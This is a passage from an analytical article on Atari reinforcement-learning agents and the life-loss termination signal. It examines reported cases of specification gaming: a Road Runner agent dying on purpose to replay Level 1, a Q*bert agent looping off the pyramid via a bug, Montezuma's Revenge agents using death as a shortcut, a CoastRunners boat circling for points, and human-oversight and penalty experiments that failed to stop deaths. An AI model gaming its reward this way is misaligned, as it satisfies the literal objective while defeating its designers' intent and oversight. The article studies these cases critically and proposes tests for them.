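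Some of the signal's apparent benefit in such games could therefore come from the serve. A researcher could check this by having the code press the key after every lost life under both conventions. Toromanoff and colleagues write that a general agent should learn the key press, and they don't regard it as a bug. But they added a rule that ends an episode after five minutes without reward, mainly because an emulator bug left some games stuck forever.

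### Newer agents

By the late 2010s, researchers were getting very high scores without the signal. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al.) presented R2D2, an agent whose recurrent network carries memory from one step to the next. R2D2 scored four times as high as the previous best agent on a set of 57 games and exceeded human-level performance in 52 of them. It trained without life-loss termination and with a discount factor of 0.997, according to passages from the paper quoted in *Paper 18* (kiiiiii123, 2020).

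Clark and colleagues also left the signal out of the main Atari experiments with their agent, Beyond the Rainbow, which matched or exceeded human experts in 52 of 60 games after 200 million frames. Both results show that an agent can learn to play most Atari games well without being told when it has lost a life, so calling the signal "essential" is too strong for agents since DQN. They don't show what the signal would have added, because both agents differ from DQN in many other ways.

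The discount factor may have helped. Beyond the Rainbow used 0.997, as R2D2 did, while DQN used 0.99. A higher discount factor weakens the incentive to die early for a quicker respawn, so it provides some of the benefit of life-loss termination without cutting off the rewards that come after a lost life. This is a conjecture, because no published comparison described here varies both settings together.

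Clark and colleagues tested the signal directly. They trained their agent three times with life information, meaning the terminal flag without a reset, and evaluated it on Atari-5, five games whose scores closely track performance on the full benchmark. The games are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. They summarised the scores with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

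They concluded that results obtained with life information are "invalid for comparison" with results obtained without it. Their evidence is a graph, with no figures in the text. They also describe the test inconsistently, mentioning three games in the text but Atari-5, a set of five, in the caption. The signal can't have affected all five games, because Double Dunk is a basketball game without lives. An average over a small set can also hide a gain in one game and a loss in another. Scores for each game would be more useful for deciding when to use the signal.

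Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, asked whether a conclusion about two algorithms still holds when the termination rule changes. They trained groups of ten networks that took turns playing and learned from a shared memory. In most of 55 games, the individual networks played worse than a single Double DQN agent trained on the same amount of data. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values.

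Those experiments used game-over termination. Only one of the ten networks plays in each episode, so the other nine go a long time without playing when episodes are long. Lin and colleagues suspected that episode length might matter for this reason, so they repeated the comparison with life-loss termination, using five runs. The individual networks still did worse than the single agent.

The rerun shows that a comparison between two algorithms can come out the same way under either convention, provided both algorithms use the same one. Comparing a new agent trained with the signal against published scores from agents trained without it, or the reverse, can be misleading. The rerun doesn't show which convention gives higher scores, because it wasn't designed to test that.

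### Short training runs

The early advantage in Breakout suggests that the signal would matter most when an agent has little time to learn. One popular benchmark allows only 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. The learning curves from Roderick and colleagues make a benefit there plausible, but they can't establish one because the first test came after 250,000 steps.

Some agents built for short training runs learn a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue, and practise on its predictions. If the model learns to predict terminal flags at lost lives, these imagined games will also end at the first death. The signal would then affect both the real and the imagined experience that the agent learns from, so results from DQN may be a poor guide to the size of its effect.

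### Which games gain and which lose

The signal cannot make a difference in games without lives, such as Pong. Among games with lives, it should help most where the agent earns points at a steady rate and a new life offers nothing better than the old one. In those games, staying alive is a good proxy for scoring, and the signal teaches the agent to stay alive earlier in training. Breakout and Seaquest are such games, and the gains measured in them are the best evidence that the signal helps. With enough training, an agent may learn to stay alive without the signal. DQN did so in Breakout, but not in Seaquest within 200 million frames.

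The signal should hurt agents that have to risk many deaths to find their next reward. Montezuma's Revenge is the obvious example, but there is only weak evidence that the signal hurts agents in hard-exploration games generally. Bellemare and colleagues list seven games that combine difficult exploration with rare rewards. In two of these games, Venture and Gravitar, A3C+ scored zero in both conditions and 246 and 239, respectively. These scores are too low to show whether the signal helps or hurts.

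The life-loss signal can also lower scores in games where a well-timed death leads to easier points, because an agent trained with the signal avoids that death. Its play may look more sensible to a person watching, but it will earn fewer points than an agent that has learned when to die.

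## Why did a Road Runner agent score more by dying?

Road Runner is the best-known game in which an agent can gain points by dying. Saunders and colleagues report that an agent can learn to kill itself on purpose at a precise time so that it repeats part of Level 1. It earns more points there than it would on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

The researchers found this behaviour while testing whether human oversight could prevent deaths on Level 1, so the game's scoring rewarded the outcome they were trying to prevent. They call the behaviour a local optimum that "a human gamer would never be stuck in".

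### Why the agent doesn't move on to Level 2

Dying gives the agent a higher expected discounted return when γᵏ × W is greater than V, where γ is the discount factor, k is the number of steps until play resumes, W is the value of the repeated stretch of Level 1, and V is the value of carrying on into Level 2.

V is low for a beginner. On Level 2, running left still keeps the bird safe from the Coyote, according to Lobsterzelda, but the player also has to jump, sometimes over a land mine and the pit just behind it. An agent that has only learned to run and eat seed will soon die.

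In the earlier example, a new life is worth 12 and starts after 40 steps, so dying is worth 8.0. The agent should die if it plays Level 2 so badly that carrying on is worth only 3, but it should stay alive if it could play well enough to make carrying on worth more than 8.0.

The agent has to practise on Level 2 to become that good, and each deliberate death on Level 1 postpones the practice. If the agent dies at the chosen spot slightly less often, it reaches Level 2 slightly more often with no more skill than before, and its average return falls. The learning algorithm then makes the death more likely again. The policy is therefore a local optimum, since small changes make it worse even though a very different policy that includes jumping would do better. The agent may escape eventually, because random exploration will still take it to Level 2 now and then.

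The discount factor makes escape harder. Lobsterzelda's run through sixteen levels took 48,588 frames, or about 3,000 per level. If the agent picks an action every fourth frame, as DQN does, a level lasts about 760 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for about 0.05% of its value. At the end of Level 1, the points on Level 3 and beyond are therefore worth almost nothing to the agent, so it has little incentive to play through a few bad games on Level 2 to reach them, as a person might.

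In a footnote, Saunders and colleagues write that Road Runner gives agents an incentive to avoid dying on Level 1, but that their agents don't become good enough to learn this. This can be reconciled with their account of the exploit if dying on Level 1 gains points for a beginner but loses them for a player who has mastered Level 2.

### How often the agent can repeat the trick

The agent loses a life each time it repeats part of Level 1. According to the Farama Foundation's page on the game, the player starts with three lives, and the page mentions no way to earn more. If there are no bonus lives, the agent respawns only after its first two deaths, so it can repeat part of the level at most twice per game.

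Two repeats can still raise the final score. Suppose each repeat earns A points, each life on Level 2 earns B points, and a player who dies on Level 2 restarts there. After its first pass through Level 1, an agent that moves on at once has three lives for Level 2 and earns 3B. An agent that first dies twice on Level 1 earns 2A + B, which is more than 3B whenever A is greater than B.

If a repeat earns 1,500 points and a life on Level 2 earns 500, an agent that dies twice to get repeats scores 3,500 points, while one that spends all three lives on Level 2 scores 1,500. If the agent learned to earn 5,000 points per life from Level 2 onwards, dying twice would leave it with 8,000 points instead of 15,000. The trick therefore raises a weak player's score even without discounting, but greatly lowers a strong player's.

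With bonus lives, deliberate death might raise even an expert's score. If the game gave an extra life for a certain number of points, and one repeat earned that many, the agent could die and replay the same stretch of road until it hit a time limit.

Saunders and colleagues also don't say exactly where the player restarts. Since the death has to come at a precise time, the restart point probably depends on how far the player has got, perhaps through checkpoints along the road. The player can't always control the timing to the frame, either. Lobsterzelda (2019) explains in *Submission #6392* that after catching the bird, the Coyote slides forward for a few frames and then carries it off the screen before the player loses a life. An obstacle can still hit the Coyote during the slide. The wait before the life is lost adds to k, so a death by Coyote is slightly less attractive than a quicker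 death.

An agent that could count its lives would stop dying on purpose on its last one. Saunders and colleagues gave their agent a cropped greyscale image of the game, 42 by 42 pixels, which may not have included a readable display of lives. But the agent's network contained an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next, so it could in principle have kept track of its deaths. The researchers don't report whether the agent behaved differently on its last life.

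### Where the claim comes from

Deliberate death in Road Runner is a well-known example, but the evidence for it is limited. Saunders and colleagues describe the exploit in a single paragraph and link to videos of their agents. They don't report the agent's score with and without the exploit, or what share of its deaths were deliberate.

They do offer one way to tell deliberate deaths from accidents, which is to check whether reward rises with the death rate, as it should when an agent is dying for points. In a graph of one Road Runner run, the death rate jumps several times before the agent learns the exploit. They don't count those jumps as the exploit because the reward fell each time.

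Saunders and colleagues present the exploit as already known and cite the 2016 paper on exploration bonuses by Bellemare and colleagues, but that paper doesn't describe it. In its appendix, Bellemare and colleagues give what they call a rough taxonomy of Atari games. They first separate the easy games, which an agent can explore well enough by occasionally acting at random, from those that need a better method. They then split the easy games by whether such an agent finds a score exploit, meaning that it maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective.

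Bellemare and colleagues list eight games with a score exploit: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up'n Down. They don't explain the exploits, and they say they make no direct use of the distinction in the paper. They put Q*bert, the other main game in which agents have learned to die on purpose, with the games that are hard to explore instead.

The Road Runner exploit they had in mind may not have involved dying. The object of the game is to outrun the Coyote, according to Arcade History's *Road Runner [Model CX2663]*, so any way of collecting points without getting ahead of him would fit their definition. For example, a player could stay near the trucks and keep luring the Coyote into them, since each truck that hits him earns 1,000 points and he comes back after a few seconds. This is a guess, but it would explain the high scores better than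 dying does.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner by using an exploit that "differs greatly from human play". The paper presents an agent that learns partly from recordings of human players. Its Road Runner recordings contained only 5,574 steps, the smallest set for any of its games and about six minutes of play at DQN's pace. The best human score among them was 20,200 points.

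Dying isn't mentioned here either, and "superhuman" is a poor description of the agent that Saunders and colleagues saw, which repeated part of Level 1 because it was bad at Level 2. Scoring more than 20,200 points takes over 200 piles of seed or more than 20 truck hits, and an agent that weak is unlikely to manage that with two extra passes through part of the easiest level. Unless the game gives bonus lives, the two papers are probably describing different tricks, or the same trick at very different levels of skill.

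High scores in Road Runner don't require deliberate deaths. A3C averaged 41,059 points, about twice the score in the best human recording, in the setting that Bellemare and colleagues label deterministic with the life-loss signal. An agent trained with that signal gets no credit for points it earns after a respawn, so it had no reason to die to repeat a level.

The exploit reached a wider audience through AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of examples of specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the copy published as *Specification Gaming Examples*, the Road Runner entry credits Saunders and colleagues and describes an agent that kills itself at the end of Level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2". The kottke.org post *How AI Agents Cheat* repeats the entry. Neither is independent evidence, since both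 go back to the same experiment.

The entry also changes the explanation Saunders and colleagues gave, from the agent dying because it can earn more on Level 1 to the agent dying to avoid a loss. But Road Runner doesn't subtract points for dying, and a death uses up a life on either level, so the agent isn't protecting its score or its lives. By moving on, it would lose the chance to replay Level 1. The entry is roughly right if "losing" means earning little before the next death, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent fears defeat.

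The phrase "at the end of level 1" is also more specific than "at a precise time", and the published death rate allows a rough check of it. Without any oversight, the agent died on Level 1 about once every 200 frames, so three lives would last about 600. A player needs about 3,000 emulator frames to finish the level. If the death rate also uses emulator frames, the average game ended long before that. If Saunders and colleagues were counting the agent's decisions, each lasting about four frames, three lives would last about 2,400 emulator frames, or most of the level. The rate probably also includes many accidental deaths, so it can't show where the deliberate ones happened.

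### How the agent was trained

Saunders and colleagues used A3C for Road Runner and Pong, and a version of DQN for Space Invaders. The A3C agent had a discount factor of 0.99 and updated its policy every 20 steps. The researchers left its rewards unclipped and, in Road Runner, divided them by 100, so a pile of seed counted as 1, a mine that hit the Coyote as 2, and a truck that hit him as 10.

With unclipped rewards, the agent has a strong reason to return to any stretch where trucks often hit the Coyote. Lobsterzelda got him run over several times on Level 1, so truck hits may partly explain why the repeat earned so many points. Saunders and colleagues don't say which rewards the agent was collecting.

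It matters more whether rewards after a respawn counted towards the agent's return. The appendix to their paper lists life-loss termination in the settings for the DQN agent but not for A3C. This suggests that A3C's episodes ended only at game over, although the appendix may be incomplete.

The code supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. Saunders and colleagues based their A3C agent on OpenAI's Universe Starter Agent, whose standard Atari set-up shrinks the screen and logs each episode but has no equivalent of the EpisodicLifeEnv wrapper. Evans, Firoiu and colleagues released the code for the experiments in *Human intervention reinforcement learning*. It adds further wrappers to the games so that certain outcomes count as catastrophes. Such wrappers could also change when an episode ends, which the introduction to the code doesn't explain.

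The design of Saunders and colleagues' penalty experiment is better evidence. They made the penalty for a catastrophe so large that later rewards could never outweigh it. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe is a death, this precaution makes sense only if the agent's return includes rewards it gets after dying.

The exploit also implies game-over termination. With life-loss termination, the points from the repeated stretch would not have counted towards the value of dying. Game-over termination therefore very likely made the exploit learnable, but Saunders and colleagues didn't test this by training the same agent with life-loss termination.

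### A penalty larger than the best score

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could stop the deaths. After an initial period of human oversight, nothing prevented the agent from dying on Level 1, but it received a large negative reward for doing so. They set the penalty 15,000 higher than the best score their agents had reached without oversight. They don't specify whether the 15,000 is in game points or in rewards after division by 100, but the penalty exceeds the best score in either case.

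With a penalty P, dying pays only if

γᵏ × W − P > V

Because P is larger than anything the agent could earn after the respawn, the left-hand side is always negative, so the agent no longer gains by deliberately dying on Level 1. Even an agent that is bound to die there does better to delay it, because the discount factor shrinks later penalties. Reaching Level 2 is better still, since deaths there carry no penalty.

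The agent died much less often than one without oversight, which lost more than ten thousand lives on Level 1 during training. But its death rate didn't seem to be falling towards zero. Saunders and colleagues report that at random times the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. The resulting large negative rewards greatly lowered its return, so these deaths were not deliberate in the sense of the original exploit.

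Saunders and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. In a short version of the paper published in 2018, they explain how this could happen. Once the agent avoids the forbidden action, its new experience no longer contains examples of it. As training continues, the network forgets that the action is bad, and the agent eventually tries it again. A3C is especially prone to this because, unlike DQN, it has no replay memory to keep old deaths available for learning.

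They demonstrated forgetting only in Pong, where they forbade the agent to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. They blocked the forbidden moves from reaching the game and counted how often the agent still attempted them. They then removed two possible causes, separately and together: the randomness of the policy, which sometimes picks an unlikely action, and further learning, which they stopped by setting the learning rate to zero.

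| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't make the attempts rarer while the agent was still learning. They became rarer only when learning stopped. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move also kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3. These results are good evidence that continued training was undoing what the agent had learned.

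The forbidden zone in Pong has no effect on the score, so an agent has no reason to go there unless it forgets the penalty. Road Runner may be different because, before the penalty was added, the agent could earn points by dying. If its network forgot the penalty sooner than it forgot those points, dying could become attractive again. But this doesn't fit the description of an agent that dies quickly and collects one large penalty after another.

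The size of the penalty could itself have caused trouble. In a note on the DQN agent, Saunders and colleagues remark that deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't always handle extreme rewards well. A single penalty of more than 15,000, in a game where a pile of seed earns 100 points, could change the network so much that the agent loses the ability to run away. It would then die again, and the next penalty would keep it in the same bad policy. This explanation fits the sudden spells of quick deaths at least as well as forgetting does.

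Some deaths may also have gone unpunished. A human first marked the fatal actions, and a classifier trained on those decisions presumably took over later, so the penalty depended on recognising a fatal action rather than on the game's count of lives. Repeating the Pong test in Road Runner would have helped separate these explanations, because any deaths that continued after learning stopped couldn't be due to new forgetting. The short version of the paper leaves out Road Runner and gives results only for Pong and Space Invaders.

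Saunders and colleagues had more success by blocking the agent's fatal actions, first with a human overseer and then with a classifier trained to imitate the overseer. This also reduced the deaths in Road Runner but did not end them.

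## Which other Atari agents learned to die on purpose?

Apart from the Road Runner exploit, the best-documented case is an agent that repeatedly jumped off the pyramid in Q\*bert, although it may not have lost any lives by doing so. Some agents in Montezuma's Revenge seem to have used death as a shortcut, but the evidence that they did so on purpose is weaker.

### The Q\*bert loop

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, and finishes a round when every cube is the right colour. In the Atari 2600 version, the player starts with four lives and earns 25 points for each cube that reaches its final colour (Parker Brothers, 1983). A player who hops off the edge loses a life and restarts on the top cube.

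A snake called Coily chases Q\*bert, and luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500 points. The manual's method is to let Coily come close, then hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid. The disc carries Q\*bert back to the top while Coily falls. Each round has a limited number of discs.

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. The algorithm makes 798 copies of a neural network, adds different random noise to each and has every copy play one game. It then shifts the original network towards the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the best of them the most weight, and repeats the process with new copies.

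This method doesn't estimate the value of any action, so it needs neither a terminal flag nor a discount factor. A copy does well only if its total score is high. This makes γ equal to 1 in the earlier inequality, so the agent gains nothing by starting its next life sooner unless there is a time limit.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end a game at the first death because they wanted to allow "strategies that span across multiple lives". They capped each game at 25,000 steps, or nearly 28 minutes of play. They also left rewards unclipped, so luring Coily off the pyramid in Q*bert earned as much reward as colouring 20 cubes.

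One of their agents collected some points at the start of the game and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and fell, which earned the agent points. The agent repeated this over and over.

This could have started by chance. A noisy copy of the network that jumped off with Coily close behind would have scored 500 points more than one that jumped off alone. If those points put it among the best 50, the next network would have been a little more likely to make the same jump.

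### Did the jumps cost any lives?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life with each jump, but that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, instead calls the behaviour a known bug, in which the game for some reason doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote the collection, which cites their earlier paper, so the second explanation may be a correction, although the text doesn't present it as one.

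The two explanations give the same balance of lives for each jump, but the manual's rules give a different one:

| | Lives lost | Lives gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual's rules, without a bug | 1 | 0 | −1 |

According to Parker Brothers, players earn bonus lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. They get the first after five rounds and another every four rounds after that. An agent that never finishes the first pyramid would get none. If every jump cost a life, the agent would have run out of lives after four jumps, with 2,000 points from Coily.

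Evidence from players also supports the bug explanation. The Atari Compendium, a website that collects such tricks, lists a bug in which a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, doesn't lose a life. Each jump earns 500 points, so a player can pass 100,000, where the score counter rolls over, in about 200 jumps without leaving the first pyramid. The site separately lists the agent's trick, a similar glitch in which the player jumps off to the left from a cube just below the top.

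In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started about the research, a player called FujiSkunk described jumping off just as Coily lands on the top cube. According to FujiSkunk, Coily jumps too, the death doesn't count, and the trick works every time.

Lehman and colleagues are therefore probably right, and the jump works like a flying disc that can be reused without limit. Anyone with the trained network could settle this by printing the emulator's life count at each step, but neither paper reports that count.

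Whether the agent lost a life with each jump affects how much the decision to let games span several lives mattered. If it did, ending the game at a lost life, the usual safeguard against deliberate deaths, would have stopped the loop after one jump. If it didn't, the life count never fell, and a wrapper such as EpisodicLifeEnv, which looks for a fall in that count, would have missed the best-known example of deliberate deaths outside Road Runner.

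Whether Q\*bert loses a life also affects whether "death" is the right word. Falling off the pyramid normally kills him, and the agent makes him fall because doing so gains points. But if he doesn't lose a life, the fall only looks like a death, and the agent isn't trading a life for points.

### Which score belongs to the loop?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say how many points the looping agent scored. For Q\*bert, they report three full-length training runs and give each final network's average over 30 games:

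| Run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673.3 | 6.2 |
| Worst | 5,136.7 | 4,093.9 |

The best run almost certainly used a different bug, in which the agent completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the next round, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. The network triggered this bug in only some of its games, and 22 of the 30 had low scores. If the other eight scores were each nearly a million, they would produce roughly the average and spread in the table. This bug involves no deaths, so the million-point score shouldn't be used as evidence of what an agent can earn by dying.

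The middle run's score could have come from the looping agent. Its average and spread fit 28 games of 16,675 points and two of 16,650, a difference of one cube. At 500 points per lure, the agent could have lured Coily off at most 33 times in a game. If it had kept looping until the time limit, it would have done so about once every 50 seconds. That is possible, but the paper doesn't link this score to the loop. The looping agent may not even be in the table, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained networks with five other settings for the number of top copies.

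### Death as a shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge

Dying can also be useful because of where the player restarts. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts near the two locked doors and has to bring the key back to them. A player who dies keeps the key and returns to where they entered the room, so dying after picking up the key replaces the walk back.

Bellemare and colleagues gave a DQN-based agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens. After 50 million frames it had seen 15 of the 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two. Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2017) report in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* that the agent with the bonus ended its life after taking the first key instead of retracing its steps. Two of them also worked on the rebuilt DQN used to compare termination rules in Breakout and Seaquest.

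They blame the exploration bonus, which relies on a model that treats the key and the player's position as independent. The model therefore still rates a familiar part of the room as familiar when the player is carrying a key, so walking back to the doors earns a smaller bonus than staying near where the key was.

Roderick and colleagues ended the game after a single death to test how much the bonus agent depended on spare lives. Neither their version of that agent nor Double DQN ever left the first room. Their own agent, which planned its route using a hand-made description of rooms, keys and doors, left the first room and found five more.

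This is useful evidence that the bonus agent needed spare lives, but it comes from one training run per agent. Their version of the bonus agent was also weaker than the original, finding only seven to ten rooms of the normal game in the time the original took to find 15. They wrote their own because the original code wasn't available to them, and other researchers told them they couldn't reproduce the results either.

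The bonus is also a better explanation for why the agent didn't walk back than for why it died. An agent that stays near the key will sooner or later fall or touch an enemy by accident, and the game will then put it next to the doors, still holding the key. It could therefore make progress without learning to seek death. Roderick and colleagues describe dying on purpose as a valid way out of the room, but they don't report how often the agent died soon after taking the key or whether those deaths became more frequent with training.

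Spare lives also help agents get past the skull patrolling the room. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) points out that the skull disappears after one collision, so even a second life makes it much easier to get out. The agents in that paper had only one life and still left the room in about 90% of attempts after roughly 25 million actions, so dying is convenient but not necessary.

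The shortcut may help explain why A3C+ seemed to score so much higher in this game without the life-loss signal, since an agent trained with the signal can't learn to die in order to restart beside the doors.

*Go-Explore* (2019), a paper about an agent for games that are hard to explore, describes losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge as "a strict waste of time" because the player returns to a place already seen. Its agent's training episodes in this game therefore ended when the agent lost a life. The description fits most deaths in the game, but not one just after the player has picked up the first key, because returning to a familiar place with a key can create a new situation.

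*Go-Explore* describes a shortcut through death in Pitfall, a game about crossing a jungle. If the player enters a screen from the right and soon loses a life, the game puts them on the far left, past any hazards in the middle. The paper does not report that an agent learned to use this shortcut.

Newer agents could also learn to die as a shortcut. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer without the life-loss signal. It learns multi-step skills for reaching distant parts of a game, then chooses between them and single joystick moves. Its median score in Montezuma's Revenge over five runs was 5,107.9, compared with 4,753.3 for the human reference. That score doesn't show whether Wayfarer walks back with the first key or dies while holding it.

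DQN, Rainbow and IQN, which did have the life-loss signal, all had a median of zero in the same comparison. Lintunen and Machado write that the differences in settings may have favoured these older agents. In this game, the signal may instead have put them at a disadvantage by removing the incentive to take the shortcut, although Wayfarer's skills are probably the main reason for the gap.

### Deaths that agents fail to prevent

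An agent can also die repeatedly because it hasn't learned how to survive. In Seaquest, the submarine has a limited supply of oxygen and must surface to refill it. Most of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on this game dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something. The researchers report that the agent "is not able to detect the lack of oxygen and quickly dies". They evidently attribute the deaths to running out of air, but they judged this from watching the agent play and didn't publish a count of the causes of death.

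These deaths are as predictable as the jumps in Q\*bert, but they earn the agent no points and only interrupt its shooting. With unlimited oxygen, the same policy would keep scoring, whereas the Q\*bert agent would lose its main source of points if it could no longer jump off the pyramid. The Seaquest agent doesn't learn to surface because diving and shooting is easy to learn and scores far more than random play. Surfacing would take a larger change to the policy, which small random variations rarely produce.

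A different Seaquest agent had the same weakness. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) examined the last frames before a death with a method that highlights which parts of the screen influence an agent's choices. The agent hadn't learned to surface, perhaps because it had never connected the shrinking oxygen bar with the end of the episode. If so, its training had given it no reason to seek or avoid that death.

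Damage can also be a side effect of a score exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that it describes as an Atari game. The agent circles in a lagoon and hits the same three targets each time they reappear, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Its boat repeatedly catches fire and crashes into other boats. CoastRunners is a clear score exploit but not a case of deliberate death, because the points come from the targets and the agent would have just as much reason to circle if the boat never caught fire.

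### A test for deliberate death

A researcher who calls a death deliberate should be able to show that it recurs in similar situations, raises the agent's return, and stops happening when the gain is removed. A video can show only that the death recurs, and the Seaquest deaths would also meet that criterion.

To find out whether a death raises the return, a researcher can save the game just before it and play on from there many times, letting the agent act freely in half of the runs and replacing the fatal action with a safe one in the other half. If the agent was trained with a discount factor, the comparison should use the discounted return, because dying early can raise that return while lowering the final score. For an agent trained with an evolution strategy, the comparison should use the final score.

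Removing the gain means changing the reward and retraining the agent, because a network that has stopped learning will keep jumping off the pyramid even if the jump no longer earns points. In Q\*bert, a researcher could cancel the 500 points whenever Coily falls after such a jump, leave the reward for using a disc unchanged, and see whether retrained agents still learn the loop.

The single-life experiment in Montezuma's Revenge comes close to this third check, because the agent doesn't respawn after dying and so can't use death as a shortcut. But Roderick and colleagues measured rewards and the number of rooms, which show that the agent got stuck but not whether it stopped dying after taking the key. Completing the check would require comparing how often the agent died soon after taking the key in the two versions of the game.

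The count should include only deaths of the suspected kind. In the Road Runner penalty experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a total death count would have included the spells of quick deaths and made the exploit appear to persist.

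## What happens when the agent is never told that it died?

Some researchers hide both the lost lives and the end of the game from the agent. The game still restarts after the last life, but the terminal flag never turns on. Ending an episode and resetting the world are independent events, as *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) points out for simulated robots.

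Without any flag for a lost life or game over, the value of dying on the last life is whatever the agent can earn from a new game with all its lives, rather than 0.

### What an end signal gives away

Researchers removed the signals mainly to find out what agents can learn without the game's score. An end signal gives an agent some of the same information as the score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* gives the example of Breakout, where an agent can score highly even if its only reward is +1 for every step it is alive. It has to keep returning the ball to stay alive, and the returned balls break the bricks.

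Consider an agent that receives +1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. If a flag ends the return at each death, the return is about 9.6 when the agent will die in 10 steps and about 63 when it will live for another 100. If no flag marks the death and the +1 continues in the next life, both returns are close to 100, so the agent has almost no reason to save the ball.

The same leak affects research on agents that learn a reward function from people. The developers of imitation, a software library for this research, warn that in some popular test tasks an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, several of the library's algorithms will not train on tasks with episodes of varying length. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tests for this problem. The agent can end the episode early or continue to a time limit, and every step earns +1 in one test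 and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the first test and badly in the second.

### Curiosity without a score or an ending

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested agents without game rewards or end signals in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agent's only reward came from its failure to predict what would happen next. A second network received the current screen and the chosen action and predicted a compressed description of the next screen:

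curiosity reward = (predicted description − actual description)²

The reward is high in places the agent has rarely visited and falls as the second network learns to predict them. The researchers used the game's score only to measure how well the agent played. They tried several ways of compressing the screen. The curious agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when the compression was trained to reveal which action the agent had taken, and in 70% when it came from an untrained network. A random player is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity worked poorly.

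For an agent that is never told it died, death is an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The researchers report that their agents did avoid dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, a new game replaces the complicated patterns of a half-broken wall with the familiar full wall.

This explanation accounts better for an agent avoiding game over than for it avoiding the loss of a life. If the agent misses a ball but has others left, the bricks it has broken stay broken, and it loses only the time until the next serve. The explanation also implies that an agent stuck somewhere dull would have a reason to die. It is plausible but untested, because the researchers don't report how often their agents died or compare them with the same agents trained with an end signal.

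### The game-over cycle

Some of the same researchers then studied agents with both kinds of reward in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), using a different curiosity bonus. The bonus is the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random weights, and this error is large on unfamiliar screens.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents whose curiosity return continued across game overs found more rooms than agents whose return stopped at each game over, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues argue that cutting off the return at game over can make an agent too cautious to try difficult manoeuvres, much as life-loss termination can. The only real consequence of a game over is that the agent must replay the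 familiar opening.

They did not extend this to rewards from the game itself. They warn that if those rewards also counted across game overs, an agent could find a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this "in an endless cycle".

Suppose a reward of 1 lies 50 steps from the start, and losing all lives afterwards takes 30 steps. The agent can then collect the reward once every 80 steps. If it plays on instead, it finds a reward of 1 every 200 steps. Just after collecting the first reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

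cycle: 0.99⁸⁰ + 0.99¹⁶⁰ + … ≈ 0.81

playing on: 0.99²⁰⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰⁰ + … ≈ 0.15

The agent should end the game. A higher discount factor doesn't change this, because repeatedly ending the game and starting a new one also earns more per step than playing on. At a discount factor of 0.999, the cycle is worth about 12.0 and playing on is worth about 4.5. Turning on the terminal flag at game over excludes rewards from later games from the return, so the cycle is worth 0 and the agent plays on.

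Unlike the Road Runner exploit, the cycle can go on forever, because each new game restores the agent's lives. Burda and colleagues present the cycle as a risk that the design should avoid, and don't report that any agent learned it.

Curiosity rewards are less vulnerable because they fade. If the bonus for the nth visit to a place is 1/√n, the early reward in the example is worth 0.1 after 100 visits, and the cycle is worth at most about 0.08. A single new reward 200 steps ahead would be worth 0.13, so the agent would keep playing.

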